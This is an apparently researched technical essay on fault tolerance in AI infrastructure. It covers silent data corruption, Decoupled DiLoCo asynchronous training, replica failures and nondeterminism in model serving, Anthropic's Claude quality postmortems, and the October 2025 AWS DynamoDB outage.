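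Spanner therefore also uses checksums and looks for impossible results, such as a sorted list that is out of order. If a check fails, the server stops. This turns a wrong answer into a crash, which a majority vote can handle. Bacon reports that Spanner detected or prevented silent corruption several times a week, and that some errors still got through.

Bacon also estimates how many wrong results a faulty chip gives before engineers remove it. Suppose it makes *R* errors an hour when busy, and engineers remove it after *K* detected errors. A fraction *D* of its errors are detectable, and a fraction *E* reach Spanner's users undetected. The chip spends a fraction *H* of its time on programs that can reveal errors, and a fraction *Q* on Spanner. The time to removal is *K*/(*RHD*) hours, and users get *RQE* wrong results an hour, so the total is

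*K* × (*E*/*D*) × (*Q*/*H*)

The error rate cancels out. A chip that fails ten times as often does no more harm in total, because engineers remove it ten times sooner. Better checks reduce the harm by raising *D*. The formula doesn't apply to chips that fail so rarely that they are retired before anyone notices.

Bad data can also come from people. On 12 June 2025, a policy change with blank fields entered the Spanner tables that Google uses to authorise requests. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), its systems copied the data around the world within seconds. The software that read it could not handle the blanks and crashed, and the fast, reliable copying made this failure worse. According to CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*, engineers found the cause within ten minutes, but the incident lasted almost seven and a half hours.

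### A database compared with a model's state

Training requires far fewer decisions than a database does, but each one changes much more data. If each of F1's writes were 4 kilobytes, the size Corbett and colleagues used in speed tests, the database would change about 3 megabytes a second. Training a model like Beam, at one step every 20 seconds, would change about a terabyte of weights per step, or 50 gigabytes a second on average.

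Reaching agreement takes little time compared with a 20-second training step, so the volume of data is the harder problem. Meta's system for training on 100,000 GPUs uses consensus only for step numbers, not for gradients or weights.

A model's working memory changes in smaller amounts but much more often. As it writes, the largest Llama 3 model stores about half a megabyte of keys and values in this memory for each token. At 50 tokens a second, that is 25 megabytes a second, well within the capacity of a datacentre link. But if distant sites had to agree on every token before the model could write the next, F1's delay of 72.3 milliseconds would limit it to about 14 tokens a second. Agreeing once per reply would avoid most of the delay, though a crash could force the model to start a reply again. The sites could also store only the text, from which another copy of the model can recompute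 the working memory.

Many instances could share a long-term memory in a database like Spanner. If a million instances each saved one note a minute, they would make about 17,000 writes a second. That is over 20 times F1's rate but tiny compared with Spanner's billion queries a second, although that figure includes reads, which need less coordination than writes. A single shared plan would be much harder to maintain. If each change had to take account of the previous one, the instances could make only 14 changes a second in total, and each would get a turn about once every 20 hours.

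## Decoupled DiLoCo: training without waiting for failed machines

Spanner stops confirming changes when it can't reach a majority of its replicas. Training can be more flexible because averaging two copies of a model that have trained apart for a short time usually gives a working model, whereas averaging two account balances of 400 and 500 gives a figure that is wrong for everyone. In April 2026, Google published a training method that relies on this, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Groups of chips train separately and merge what they learn, so a failure in one group doesn't stop the others.

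### Training apart and merging the changes

The method builds on DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which dates from 2023. DiLoCo divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner has a complete copy of the model and its own share of the training data, and trains in the ordinary way with an optimiser such as AdamW. Chips within a learner still work in step with one another, but the learners exchange nothing until they have each taken *H* steps. They then merge their changes:

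Δ = (1/*M*) × the sum over all learners of (θ_old − θ_*m*)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Here *M* is the number of learners, θ_old is the set of weights they all had after the last merge, and θ_*m* is learner *m*'s current set of weights. OuterOpt is a second optimiser that treats the average change, Δ, as if it were a gradient.

Suppose two learners both start with a weight of 0.500. After *H* steps on different data, one has 0.440 and the other 0.480. Their weights fell by 0.060 and 0.020, so Δ, the average, is 0.040. The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ from 0.500 and gives both learners 0.460, which is the average of their weights.

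DiLoCo works much better when the outer optimiser has momentum, meaning it keeps moving in the direction of earlier merges. It stores a running total *v* for each weight. At each merge, *v* becomes 0.9*v* + Δ, and the weight then falls by η(Δ + 0.9*v*). With η = 0.5 and *v* starting at zero, the first merge lowers the weight by 0.038 to 0.462. If Δ is only 0.020 at the next merge, the weight still falls by 0.035, because *v* carries over part of the first change.

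Merging every *H* steps divides the total traffic by *H*, but the traffic comes in a burst at each merge. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads it out by dividing the model into fragments and merging them in turn. Google's experiments use 24 fragments and *H* = 24, so the learners exchange one fragment every step and each fragment every 24 steps. They keep training during each exchange and use the merged fragment when it arrives about two steps later.

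For a model the size of Beam, with 501 billion weights at two bytes each, a fragment would be about 42 gigabytes. Sending one fragment every 20-second step would take 17 gigabits a second, compared with 400 for a full set of gradients. When Google tried sending the changes with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the loss rose by only 0.09%. That would cut the rate to about 4 gigabits a second. With 2 bits, the loss rose by 32%.

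Both earlier versions still need every learner to take part in every merge, so one broken learner can stop them all.

### Merging whichever copies arrive

Decoupled DiLoCo adds a central program, the synchroniser, which holds the official copy of the weights. It runs on ordinary processors, and the learners send their fragments to it instead of to one another. A merge works as follows:

1. After every step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. It then starts its next step without waiting for a reply.
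2. When a fragment's turn comes, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. Google usually sets this quorum at one.
3. If there is time to spare, the synchroniser waits a little longer so that more learners can join.
4. It collects the fragment from every learner that reported, merges the changes and applies the outer optimiser.
5. It sends the new fragment to the learners, which overwrite their own versions.

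The spare time in step 3 comes from the two training steps during which a fragment may travel. If each training step takes 20 seconds, the synchroniser has 40 seconds. The quorum might take 5 of those and the merge and transfer 20, which leaves 15 spare seconds. The synchroniser uses part of them.

Learners that have done more work count for more. Each one's weight in the average is

tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

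Suppose learner A processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps, while learner B lost half its chips and processed 12 million in the same number of steps. A's weight is 24 × 1 = 24 and B's is 12 × 0.5 = 6. A counts four times as much as B, although it processed only twice as many tokens, because changes based on more data per step are less noisy. If A's change is 0.060 and B's is 0.020, as in the earlier example, Δ is 0.052 instead of 0.040.

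Another adjustment keeps the size of the merged change steady. Each learner's change can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight, and Douillard and colleagues found that different learners' arrows are almost perpendicular to each other. The average of eight perpendicular arrows of equal length is 1/√8, or about 35%, as long as each of them. Google therefore averages the lengths and directions separately and combines the results. With 16 learners, this raised a small model's average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

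### A learner that fails and comes back

If a chip breaks in one of eight learners, that learner pauses for tens of seconds while its software regroups the remaining chips. Meanwhile, the synchroniser gives it a weight of zero and merges the other seven, which don't pause. By contrast, in Meta's test of replica-level recovery, the healthy replicas stalled for about three minutes after a failure.

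After a short pause, the third learner resumes training from its old weights. Updated fragments replace those weights part by part, and the learner catches up within about 24 steps.

If it was away for long, or lost its memory, it needs a fresh copy:

1. It connects to the synchroniser and waits for the next fragment, which carries a stamp showing how far training has progressed.
2. It asks a healthy learner for its weights and optimiser averages. The healthy learner goes on training, and sends the copy once it has received a fragment with the same stamp.
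3. While the copy is on its way, the returning learner stores the new fragments that arrive.
4. It applies the stored fragments to the copy and starts training.

A failed learner loses anything it had learned but not yet sent. Its recovery can take up to 24 of the synchroniser's steps before the transfer starts to hold up the other learners.

This limit could be hard to meet over long distances. The copy contains three numbers for each weight, or about 3 terabytes for a model like Beam at two bytes per number. Sending that within 24 steps of 20 seconds takes 50 gigabits a second, about three times what the fragments need. Over a link of 5 gigabits a second, it would take 80 minutes. A company could avoid the problem by placing at least two learners at each site, so that one can send the copy to the other.

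### One official copy and many working copies

Douillard and colleagues explain the design by analogy with the CAP theorem, which states that a system can't stay both consistent and available when its network loses messages. Here, consistency means that every accelerator works from the same synchronised weights, and availability means that training continues when hardware fails. Decoupled DiLoCo lets the weights differ so that training can continue, whereas ordinary training stops to keep them consistent. The analogy is loose, because a failed chip is different from a lost message and no users read the weights during training.

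The learners don't strictly share one state, because normally no two of them have the same weights. When a merged fragment arrives, they have the same weights for that twenty-fourth of the model until their next step changes it, while the rest has been diverging for up to about 24 steps. In the original DiLoCo, all the learners had identical weights after every merge, but in Decoupled DiLoCo this never happens. Each learner also keeps its own AdamW averages, which the synchroniser doesn't merge. The learners may also be on different steps, so they aren't one computation either.

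The synchroniser holds the single official copy of the weights, with one history. Because there is only one synchroniser, a network split can't produce two rival official versions. Learners cut off from the synchroniser can keep training, but their weights drift further from the official ones the longer the split lasts. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which proposes a different way to loosen the merge, warns that training may become unstable if merges fail, because merging removes the differences between the learners' weights.

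One of Google's experiments shows how much agreement the method needs. Eight learners trained a model with 2 billion weights on two generations of TPU. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10% variation in speed.

| | Wait for all eight | Merge after the first report | First report plus a short wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodput | 84% | 100% | 100% |
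| Average score, text tests | 54.4 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| Average score, image tests | 37.6 | 25.7 | 37.0 |

Without the short wait, the synchroniser usually merged one learner at a time, and the model became much worse at interpreting images. With the wait, its scores recovered and every chip stayed busy. The method can therefore work without complete agreement, but it still needs most learners to contribute to most merges.

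Small differences between sites can also build up. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated DiLoCo between four sites over 1,000 km of fibre, with a tiny model of 22,000 weights. When each site received a slightly different version of every update, the loss was 0.8% above normal after 40 merges and 28.6% above after 640. Sending every site an exact copy after every ten merges reduced the increase at 640 merges to 0.9%. When each site instead missed 2% of the merges, the loss rose by only 0.8%, which was within the margin of error.

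### Simulated failures on 2.4 million chips

Douillard and colleagues simulated the failures of a cluster with millions of chips, because Google doesn't have that many chips available for such a test. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average and returns after a delay. A failed chip takes its whole slice (a block of connected TPUs) out of service. They trained real models on about a thousand chips and reduced the amount of data per step to match what the larger cluster would have lost.

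The table compares Decoupled DiLoCo with two forms of synchronous training. In the elastic form, the job drops the broken slice and continues with the others after a pause of tens of seconds.

| Simulated chips | Time between failures | Synchronous | Synchronous, elastic | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
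| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Google's public announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 88% with 27%. The 58% figure is a fairer baseline, because elastic training already exists and Google has used it for Gemini.

In these figures, a system with *M* learners has about the same goodput as one synchronous job with 1/*M* as many chips. Eight learners on 1.2 million chips have 150,000 each and reach 88%, the same as the elastic job on 150,000 chips. Splitting the cluster therefore spares each learner the failures of the other seven, but doesn't make it any better at handling its own. The paper also reports 100% uptime for the eight learners, but this means only that at least one was always training.

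One failure per chip per year is pessimistic. Meta's Prometheus cluster had one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of that rate. At Meta's rate, a million GPUs would fail about as often as 162,000 of Google's simulated chips, so the first row of the table is the closest match. The gain over elastic training would then be about ten percentage points, if synchronous software could regroup a million chips in tens of seconds. If the pauses were as long as those in Meta's test, the gain would be far larger.

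The lost consistency did little measurable harm to the models. A model with 5 billion weights, trained with Decoupled DiLoCo on a trillion tokens with failures at the 1.2-million-chip rate, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests. Elastic training under the same failures gave 69.7 and 59.4. Results were also close for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

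The results were less clear after further training to follow instructions. The 5-billion-weight models trained in separate learners scored about 18.5 on a knowledge test, while the synchronous model scored 21.4. On a mathematics test, the models trained in separate learners scored 35.4 without failures and 28.7 with them, while the synchronous model scored 23.8. Differences this large in both directions suggest that these tests are too noisy to show whether the method makes models worse.

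More learners improve goodput but may weaken the model. In a short training run, a 2-billion-weight model trained with 16 learners scored 1.5 to 4 points lower on image tests than one trained with eight. Douillard and colleagues expect the gap to shrink for larger models trained on more data. Some evidence supports this. Their 2-billion-weight model with eight learners was slightly behind synchronous training at 26 billion tokens and slightly ahead at 1.3 trillion. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a review of the field, also cites research in which DiLoCo improved with model size and sometimes beat ordinary training. But Google's comparisons with synchronous training stop at 9 billion weights, less than a fiftieth of Beam's size.

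The synchroniser is the least tested part of the design. The simulator can break or slow down chips, but it can't simulate a synchroniser failure. If the synchroniser stopped, learners could go on training for a while, but nothing would merge their work. Google argues that ordinary processors are very stable, and Llama 3's records support this, since such processors caused only two of its 419 interruptions. Google also divides the synchroniser into one part per learner and saves checkpoints of the whole system. However, restarting from a checkpoint would stop every learner, which the design is meant to avoid.

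### A learner that sends corrupted weights

The only failures Google simulated were lost or slow chips. Douillard and colleagues don't report a test in which a learner keeps running and sends corrupted weights, and their merging procedure doesn't check for this. The synchroniser sets each learner's influence on the merge by its tokens and steps, so a learner that calculates wrongly at full speed has full influence.

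Averaging lengths separately from directions could make a large error worse. If one of eight learners sends a change 1,000 times too long, the average length becomes (1,000 + 7)/8, or about 126 times normal. Most of the direction still comes from the seven healthy learners, so the affected part of the model would move in a mostly sensible direction, but about 126 times too far.

A single bad gradient would do much less damage, because AdamW limits how far it can move a weight. Separate learners may also contain some of the damage, because a bad gradient distorts only the faulty learner's optimiser averages unless a returning learner copies them. In synchronous training, it distorts the averages of every replica.

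Reddy's simulations suggest that some errors do much more damage than others. To save space, the simulated machines send weight changes in blocks of 32 that share one scale factor, so an error in the scale alters all 32. A language model with 70 million weights trained normally when 1% of the bits in the individual values were wrong, but training collapsed when one scale bit in a million was wrong. Reddy studied network errors, which checksums can catch. A faulty chip could produce the same wrong scale before the checksum is computed, and the checksum would then miss it.

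Researchers have designed merging rules that tolerate some false messages. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) points out that existing rules leave a lasting error when honest machines have different data and therefore send very different gradients. It proposes giving several machines some of the same data so that honest results look more alike. The weakness in existing rules would matter for Decoupled DiLoCo because its healthy learners already send nearly perpendicular changes. A change in a wrong direction wouldn't stand out, though one of the wrong length would.

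Tracing an error afterwards is easier. Which learners join a merge depends on the exact timing of messages, so by default no two runs are the same. Google's software logs every merge, failure and return, and can replay the whole run with bit-for-bit identical results. Engineers could use a replay to repeat a suspect learner's work on healthy chips.

### Training runs across distant sites

Google also tested the method over real distances. It trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The connections between sites carried only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, a rate Douillard says existing internet links can supply. A fragment of this model averages a gigabyte at two bytes per weight, so it would take 1.6 to 4 seconds to send. The transfers fitted within the training steps, and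 the job ran about as fast as it did in one datacentre.

Ordinary data parallelism was 10 to 20 times slower, or more, over the same links. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large synchronous job across sites would reserve more bandwidth.

Other groups have trained models across distant sites. *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) describes two such runs, one by the company Prime Intellect and one in China called DeepLink. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports on a model that anyone could help train over ordinary internet connections, using a method related to DiLoCo.

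| Run | Weights | Where the machines were |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Four US regions |
| Prime Intellect, INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Five countries on three continents |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Wherever participants had machines |
| DeepLink | More than 100 billion | Two Chinese cities over 1,500 km apart |

Participants in Covenant-72B could join and leave during training, and a validation system checked their contributions. The finished model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in single datacentres. These runs show that distant sites can train one good model together, but they were small by the standards of the leading companies. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100s. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) notes that nobody knows precisely how much extra computation DiLoCo would need at the scale of the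 largest models.

Google thinks the method could put idle chips to use. In one test, a job had four permanent learners and up to 12 more that came and went to mimic the daily rise and fall in demand. The extra learners cut training time by 38% without lowering test scores. Adding the same chips to a synchronous job cut training time by only 20%, partly because the job has to pause whenever chips join so that they can receive the current weights. Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, expects distant machines to supplement rather than replace the huge clusters that train the leading models.

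Meta has so far kept its copies of the model identical. Li, Golden and colleagues report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* (2026) that the company has trained synchronously across several buildings, on more than 100,000 GPUs, since Llama 4. Only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings, and 99% of those messages arrive within 85 microseconds, so they travel through at most 17 km of fibre. Meta now expects to need millions of GPUs in regions that may be more than 200 km apart, and has tested its network equipment with up to 500 km of coiled fibre.

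Even for those distances, Li and colleagues consider only "lossless" methods, which don't change the result of training. They don't want to complicate work for the teams that tune and debug the models. When training goes wrong on identical copies, those teams don't have to ask whether the merging caused it.

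## Copies of one model that gave different answers

A company can load a finished model's weights onto thousands of machines. A fault can make two of those machines answer the same question differently, but their answers can also differ when both are working properly.

### How a finished model serves its users

When a company serves a model, a program called a gateway sends each request to one of many replicas. Each replica handles many conversations at once and keeps a separate working memory for each conversation.

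*LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of answering a request. The replica first reads the whole prompt, computes the keys and values that attention will need for every token, and stores them in the KV cache. It then writes the answer one token at a time, adding each new token's keys and values to the cache. The largest Llama 3 model needs half a megabyte of cache per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 50 gigabytes. The text of that conversation, saved as a list of token numbers, fits in 400 kilobytes.

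Some operators put the two stages on different machines. DaoCloud's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes the language model GLM-5.2 running on 24 GPUs in three servers. Four groups of GPUs read prompts, and one group writes all the answers. If a reading group failed, the other three could continue, but losing the writing group would stop every answer.

### What a conversation loses when a machine fails

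If one GPU in a replica fails, the whole replica stops and loses its KV caches. Conversations on other replicas lose nothing. The operator can resume an interrupted conversation in two ways:

- Another replica recomputes the keys and values from the saved text, including the part of the answer already written. This takes almost no storage, but the replica has to read everything again.
- Another replica loads a copy of the KV cache that the first one made before it failed. This avoids most of the computation, but the copies take up memory and network capacity even when nothing fails.

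If the operator saved neither, the user has to send the request again.

Cao and colleagues simulated the first method with four replicas of a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, and made one replica fail. Only 2.7% of the requests during the disruption had been running on it. After the restart, those requests produced a first token about 26 seconds after they had originally arrived. Other users also waited longer, because three replicas now did the work of four. Across all requests, the average wait for the first token rose from 1.2 seconds to 4.7 seconds, and each later token took 1.6 times as long.

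The slowdown was similar with up to 64 replicas, but a quarter of the replicas failed in each of those tests. If only one of 64 failed, the load on each of the others would rise by 1/63, or 1.6%. A single failure therefore affects a larger service less, whereas a larger synchronous training job stops more often.

LUMEN uses the second method and spreads the copies over the least busy machines. In a test with four real replicas, it halved recovery time compared with recomputing from text. *GhostServe* (2026) warns that full copies can use up a server's memory and so make the service less reliable. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) reports that copying in the background barely reduces speed. *FailSafe* (2025) keeps a damaged replica running on its remaining GPUs, and reports 183 times faster recovery when it saves caches and loads weights as needed.

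These methods don't address faults in the software that runs the model. *GhostServe* cites a Microsoft study of 156 serious incidents in which about 60% of failures occurred in that software, including cache errors, memory leaks and crashes. A spare machine running the same software can fail in the same way.

### Three faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in software and configuration. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs. It sells access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

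| | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Configuration error | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began (2025) | 5 August | 25 August | 26 August |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Where | Mostly Anthropic's own service | Anthropic's own service, on TPUs | Anthropic's own service, on TPUs |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
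| Fix or reversal | 4 September | 2 September | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a million-token limit. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests among its servers made this much more common, and the worst hour came two days later. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

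About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This is far more than the share of requests that were misrouted, because each person sends many messages. The system also tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

The configuration error came from a setting intended to make the TPU servers faster. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

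The compiler fault affected how Claude chose its next token. Claude calculates a probability for every possible token, then normally picks at random from the most likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token even at temperature zero. The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, had converted some calculations from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers but not others.

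For example, suppose the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005. In the 16-bit format, both round to about 0.4004. If one part of a program finds the highest value in 32 bits, 0.4010, and another part keeps only tokens whose 16-bit values are at least that high, the second part discards both.

Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when it released code that fixed the mismatch. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. For some model configurations and some batch sizes (the number of requests a replica processes together), this method returned completely wrong results. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

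### Why the faults were hard to find

The wrong answers came with no error signal, as with silent corruption from defective chips. The compiler fault also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. ByteDance had seen something similar on two faulty GPUs, which made fewer errors when engineers recorded more of the calculation.

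The remedies differ, however. Replacing a TPU server wouldn't have removed the compiler fault, because the new server would have run the same software. Two TPU servers could have produced the same wrong token, so comparing a TPU with another type of chip would have been a better test. Reversing the software change fixed all the affected machines.

Anthropic tests changes on benchmarks and releases them to a small group first, but those checks missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Benchmarks are also too noisy to reveal a rare fault. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that ruined 0.8% of all answers would lower the score by only 0.6 points.

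Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, and users' reports didn't point to a single cause because the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change. It has since developed tests that better distinguish working software from broken, and it said it would run them continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating users' reports.

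OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports slightly worse results on some older hardware, which OpenAI removed. A hardware fault might have caused this, but older chips can also differ in software or number formats. Separately, a software bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

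Crashes are easier to notice, but engineers can still mistake their cause. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes strange crashes in a service that searches data for ChatGPT. OpenAI's engineers first ruled out bad hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions. They then analysed a year of crash records and found two separate problems, one machine whose processor miscalculated and an 18-year-old bug in a widely used software library. Several weeks of stress tests on the bad machine never reproduced its error.

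### Incidents in 2026

Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare put text from other customers' requests into 155 answers from the GLM-5.3 model, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*. Cloudflare, like DaoCloud, reads prompts on one group of GPUs and writes answers on another. It had set the model to accept up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the GPUs that read prompts could hold the keys and values of only 681,280.

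Cloudflare knew about this gap and expected the serving software, SGLang, to reject longer prompts, but it accepted some. SGLang also reuses cache memory without clearing it, so any part that a new request didn't fill could still hold another customer's data. All 155 answers were to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens.

Claude Code also had problems in spring 2026, although the system that runs the model was working correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three product changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and another made the model's coding worse by telling it to keep its answers short.

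Anthropic intended the remaining change to speed up sessions that had been idle for over an hour by deleting the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, the change also deleted reasoning on every later turn. From 26 March until 10 April, Claude could continue a task with less and less information about why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

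A fault that produces error messages is much quicker to find. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records elevated errors on 27 November and a fix six minutes after the first notice. By contrast, the 2025 routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix.

### Different answers without any fault

Copies of a model with identical weights can give different answers even when the hardware is working. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions, and that order can depend on how many requests a GPU is processing. Each of the GPU's processing units can do whole sums by itself when the batch of requests is large, but a small batch would leave some units idle, so the software may split each sum between several of them.

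Suppose the GPU keeps three significant digits and has to add 4, 1230 and −1230. One unit working from left to right gets 0, because 4 + 1230 = 1234, which rounds to 1230. If one unit is given the 4 and another adds the other two numbers, their combined result is 4.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, identifies changes in the batch of requests processed together as the main reason the same prompt gets different answers at temperature zero. A user can't control the batch, because it depends on how many other people are sending requests. The calculations used to run a language model normally give exactly the same result if the whole batch is the same, although many engineers had blamed the different answers on parallel calculations that finish in an unpredictable order.

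The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token then depends on the changed text.

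The researchers removed the differences by rewriting the operations that add up many numbers so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the new software and 42 with an improved version. The improved version took about 60% longer than the ordinary software, though the researchers had made little effort to optimise it.

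### Differences in state and differences in purpose

The only state that replicas of a model have in common is their weights. Each conversation has its own KV cache, and two replicas that process the same text can compute slightly different keys and values. A conversation that moves to another replica after a failure may therefore continue differently than it would have on the original one.

Replicas running the same conversation can avoid most of this problem if one of them chooses each token and sends it to the others. The text then stays identical, and only rounding differences remain in the caches. Removing those differences is harder. Software whose results don't depend on batch size isn't enough if the replicas use different hardware, as Claude's do, because different types of chip can also round differently.

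As in training, rounding makes it harder to catch faulty chips by running the same work twice. In the Feynman test, no answer appeared in more than 7.8% of the runs, so two runs chosen at random would differ more than 92% of the time, and an operator who compared complete answers would get a false alarm each time they did.

Small numerical differences can also disrupt reinforcement learning, where one set of machines generates attempts and another calculates updates from them. The ordinary method assumes that both sets use exactly the same model. When Thinking Machines trained a model with 8 billion weights without correcting for rounding differences between the two sets of machines, the model's performance collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the researchers corrected for the differences or made the calculations identical.

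A flipped bit in memory can also make one replica's weights differ from those of the other replicas. This can affect every conversation on that replica until the machine reloads the weights, whereas a flipped bit in a KV cache usually affects only one conversation. As with gradients, the harm depends on which bit flips. Flipping the lowest bit hardly changes a weight, but flipping the highest exponent bit can make the weight so large that the replica's answers are probably useless.

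Instances can share a purpose without producing the same numbers or even the same words. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so both answers were correct. In everyday use the temperature is usually above zero, so random sampling leads instances to choose different words anyway. Over a long task, a different token might lead an instance to try another method, but it could still work towards the same goal.

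Lost memories and changed instructions are more likely to affect what an instance is trying to do. An instance that no longer has its earlier reasoning may undo its own work or pursue the wrong subtask, even if its weights are intact. A change to the instructions can also affect many instances at once. When Anthropic told Claude Code to give shorter answers, coding quality fell on three different models. Comparing instances wouldn't have revealed the problem, just as it wouldn't reveal weights corrupted in training.

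## The loss of a whole region: Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has about 30% of the world market, according to Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025). It divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of datacentres within 100 km of one another, as Chan (2026) explains in *Iran’s revenge*. Customers who keep copies in several zones can usually carry on if one fails. But on 19 and 20 October 2025, a software fault disrupted the whole Northern Virginia region for 14 and a half hours, although customers' existing servers kept running throughout.

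### How an address record became empty

The domain name system (DNS) translates names into the numeric addresses computers use to reach one another. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which software constantly updates as machines join or fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes that software as having two parts. A Planner regularly writes a new plan for where traffic should go, and three Enactors, each in a different zone, independently apply the latest plan so that updates can continue if a zone fails.

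That night, two Enactors interfered with each other. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events is the one AWS gives:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and begins to update the records one by one. Unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner keeps writing new plans. Enactor B picks up plan 110 and quickly applies it to every record.
3. B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 110.
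4. A finally reaches the region's main DynamoDB record and replaces plan 110 with plan 100. Its check from step 1 is now out of date.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 100, and the record loses all its addresses.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply a newer plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

AWS had three Enactors for safety, but they had no agreed order for their changes. A delay, without any hardware failure, was enough to let an old plan overwrite a new one. Spanner's replicas avoid this problem by agreeing on the order of changes first.

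### Why new servers wouldn't start

AWS restored the addresses in under three hours, but the region took almost 12 more to recover.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's record loses its addresses and new connections fail |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the DNS record as the cause |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the addresses, and customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes |
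| 4:14 am | Engineers begin to restart the system that manages physical servers |
| 5:28 am | Some new virtual servers start, but many can't yet use the network |
| 10:36 am | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 pm | Launches of new servers are fully back to normal |
| 2:20 pm | The last main disruption ends |

AWS customers rent virtual servers, which run on AWS's physical machines. Each physical machine holds a lease from a management system, which checks the machine's state every few minutes. Those checks depend on DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage and the leases gradually ran out. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but a physical machine without a lease couldn't accept new ones.

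When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew leases across the region and became overloaded. Suppose such a system can set up 1,000 leases a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. It can handle 3,000 requests in three minutes, but if it works on 50,000 at once, they take 50 minutes, so every attempt expires unfinished and goes back into the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies before limiting new requests and restarting the management machines, which emptied the queues.

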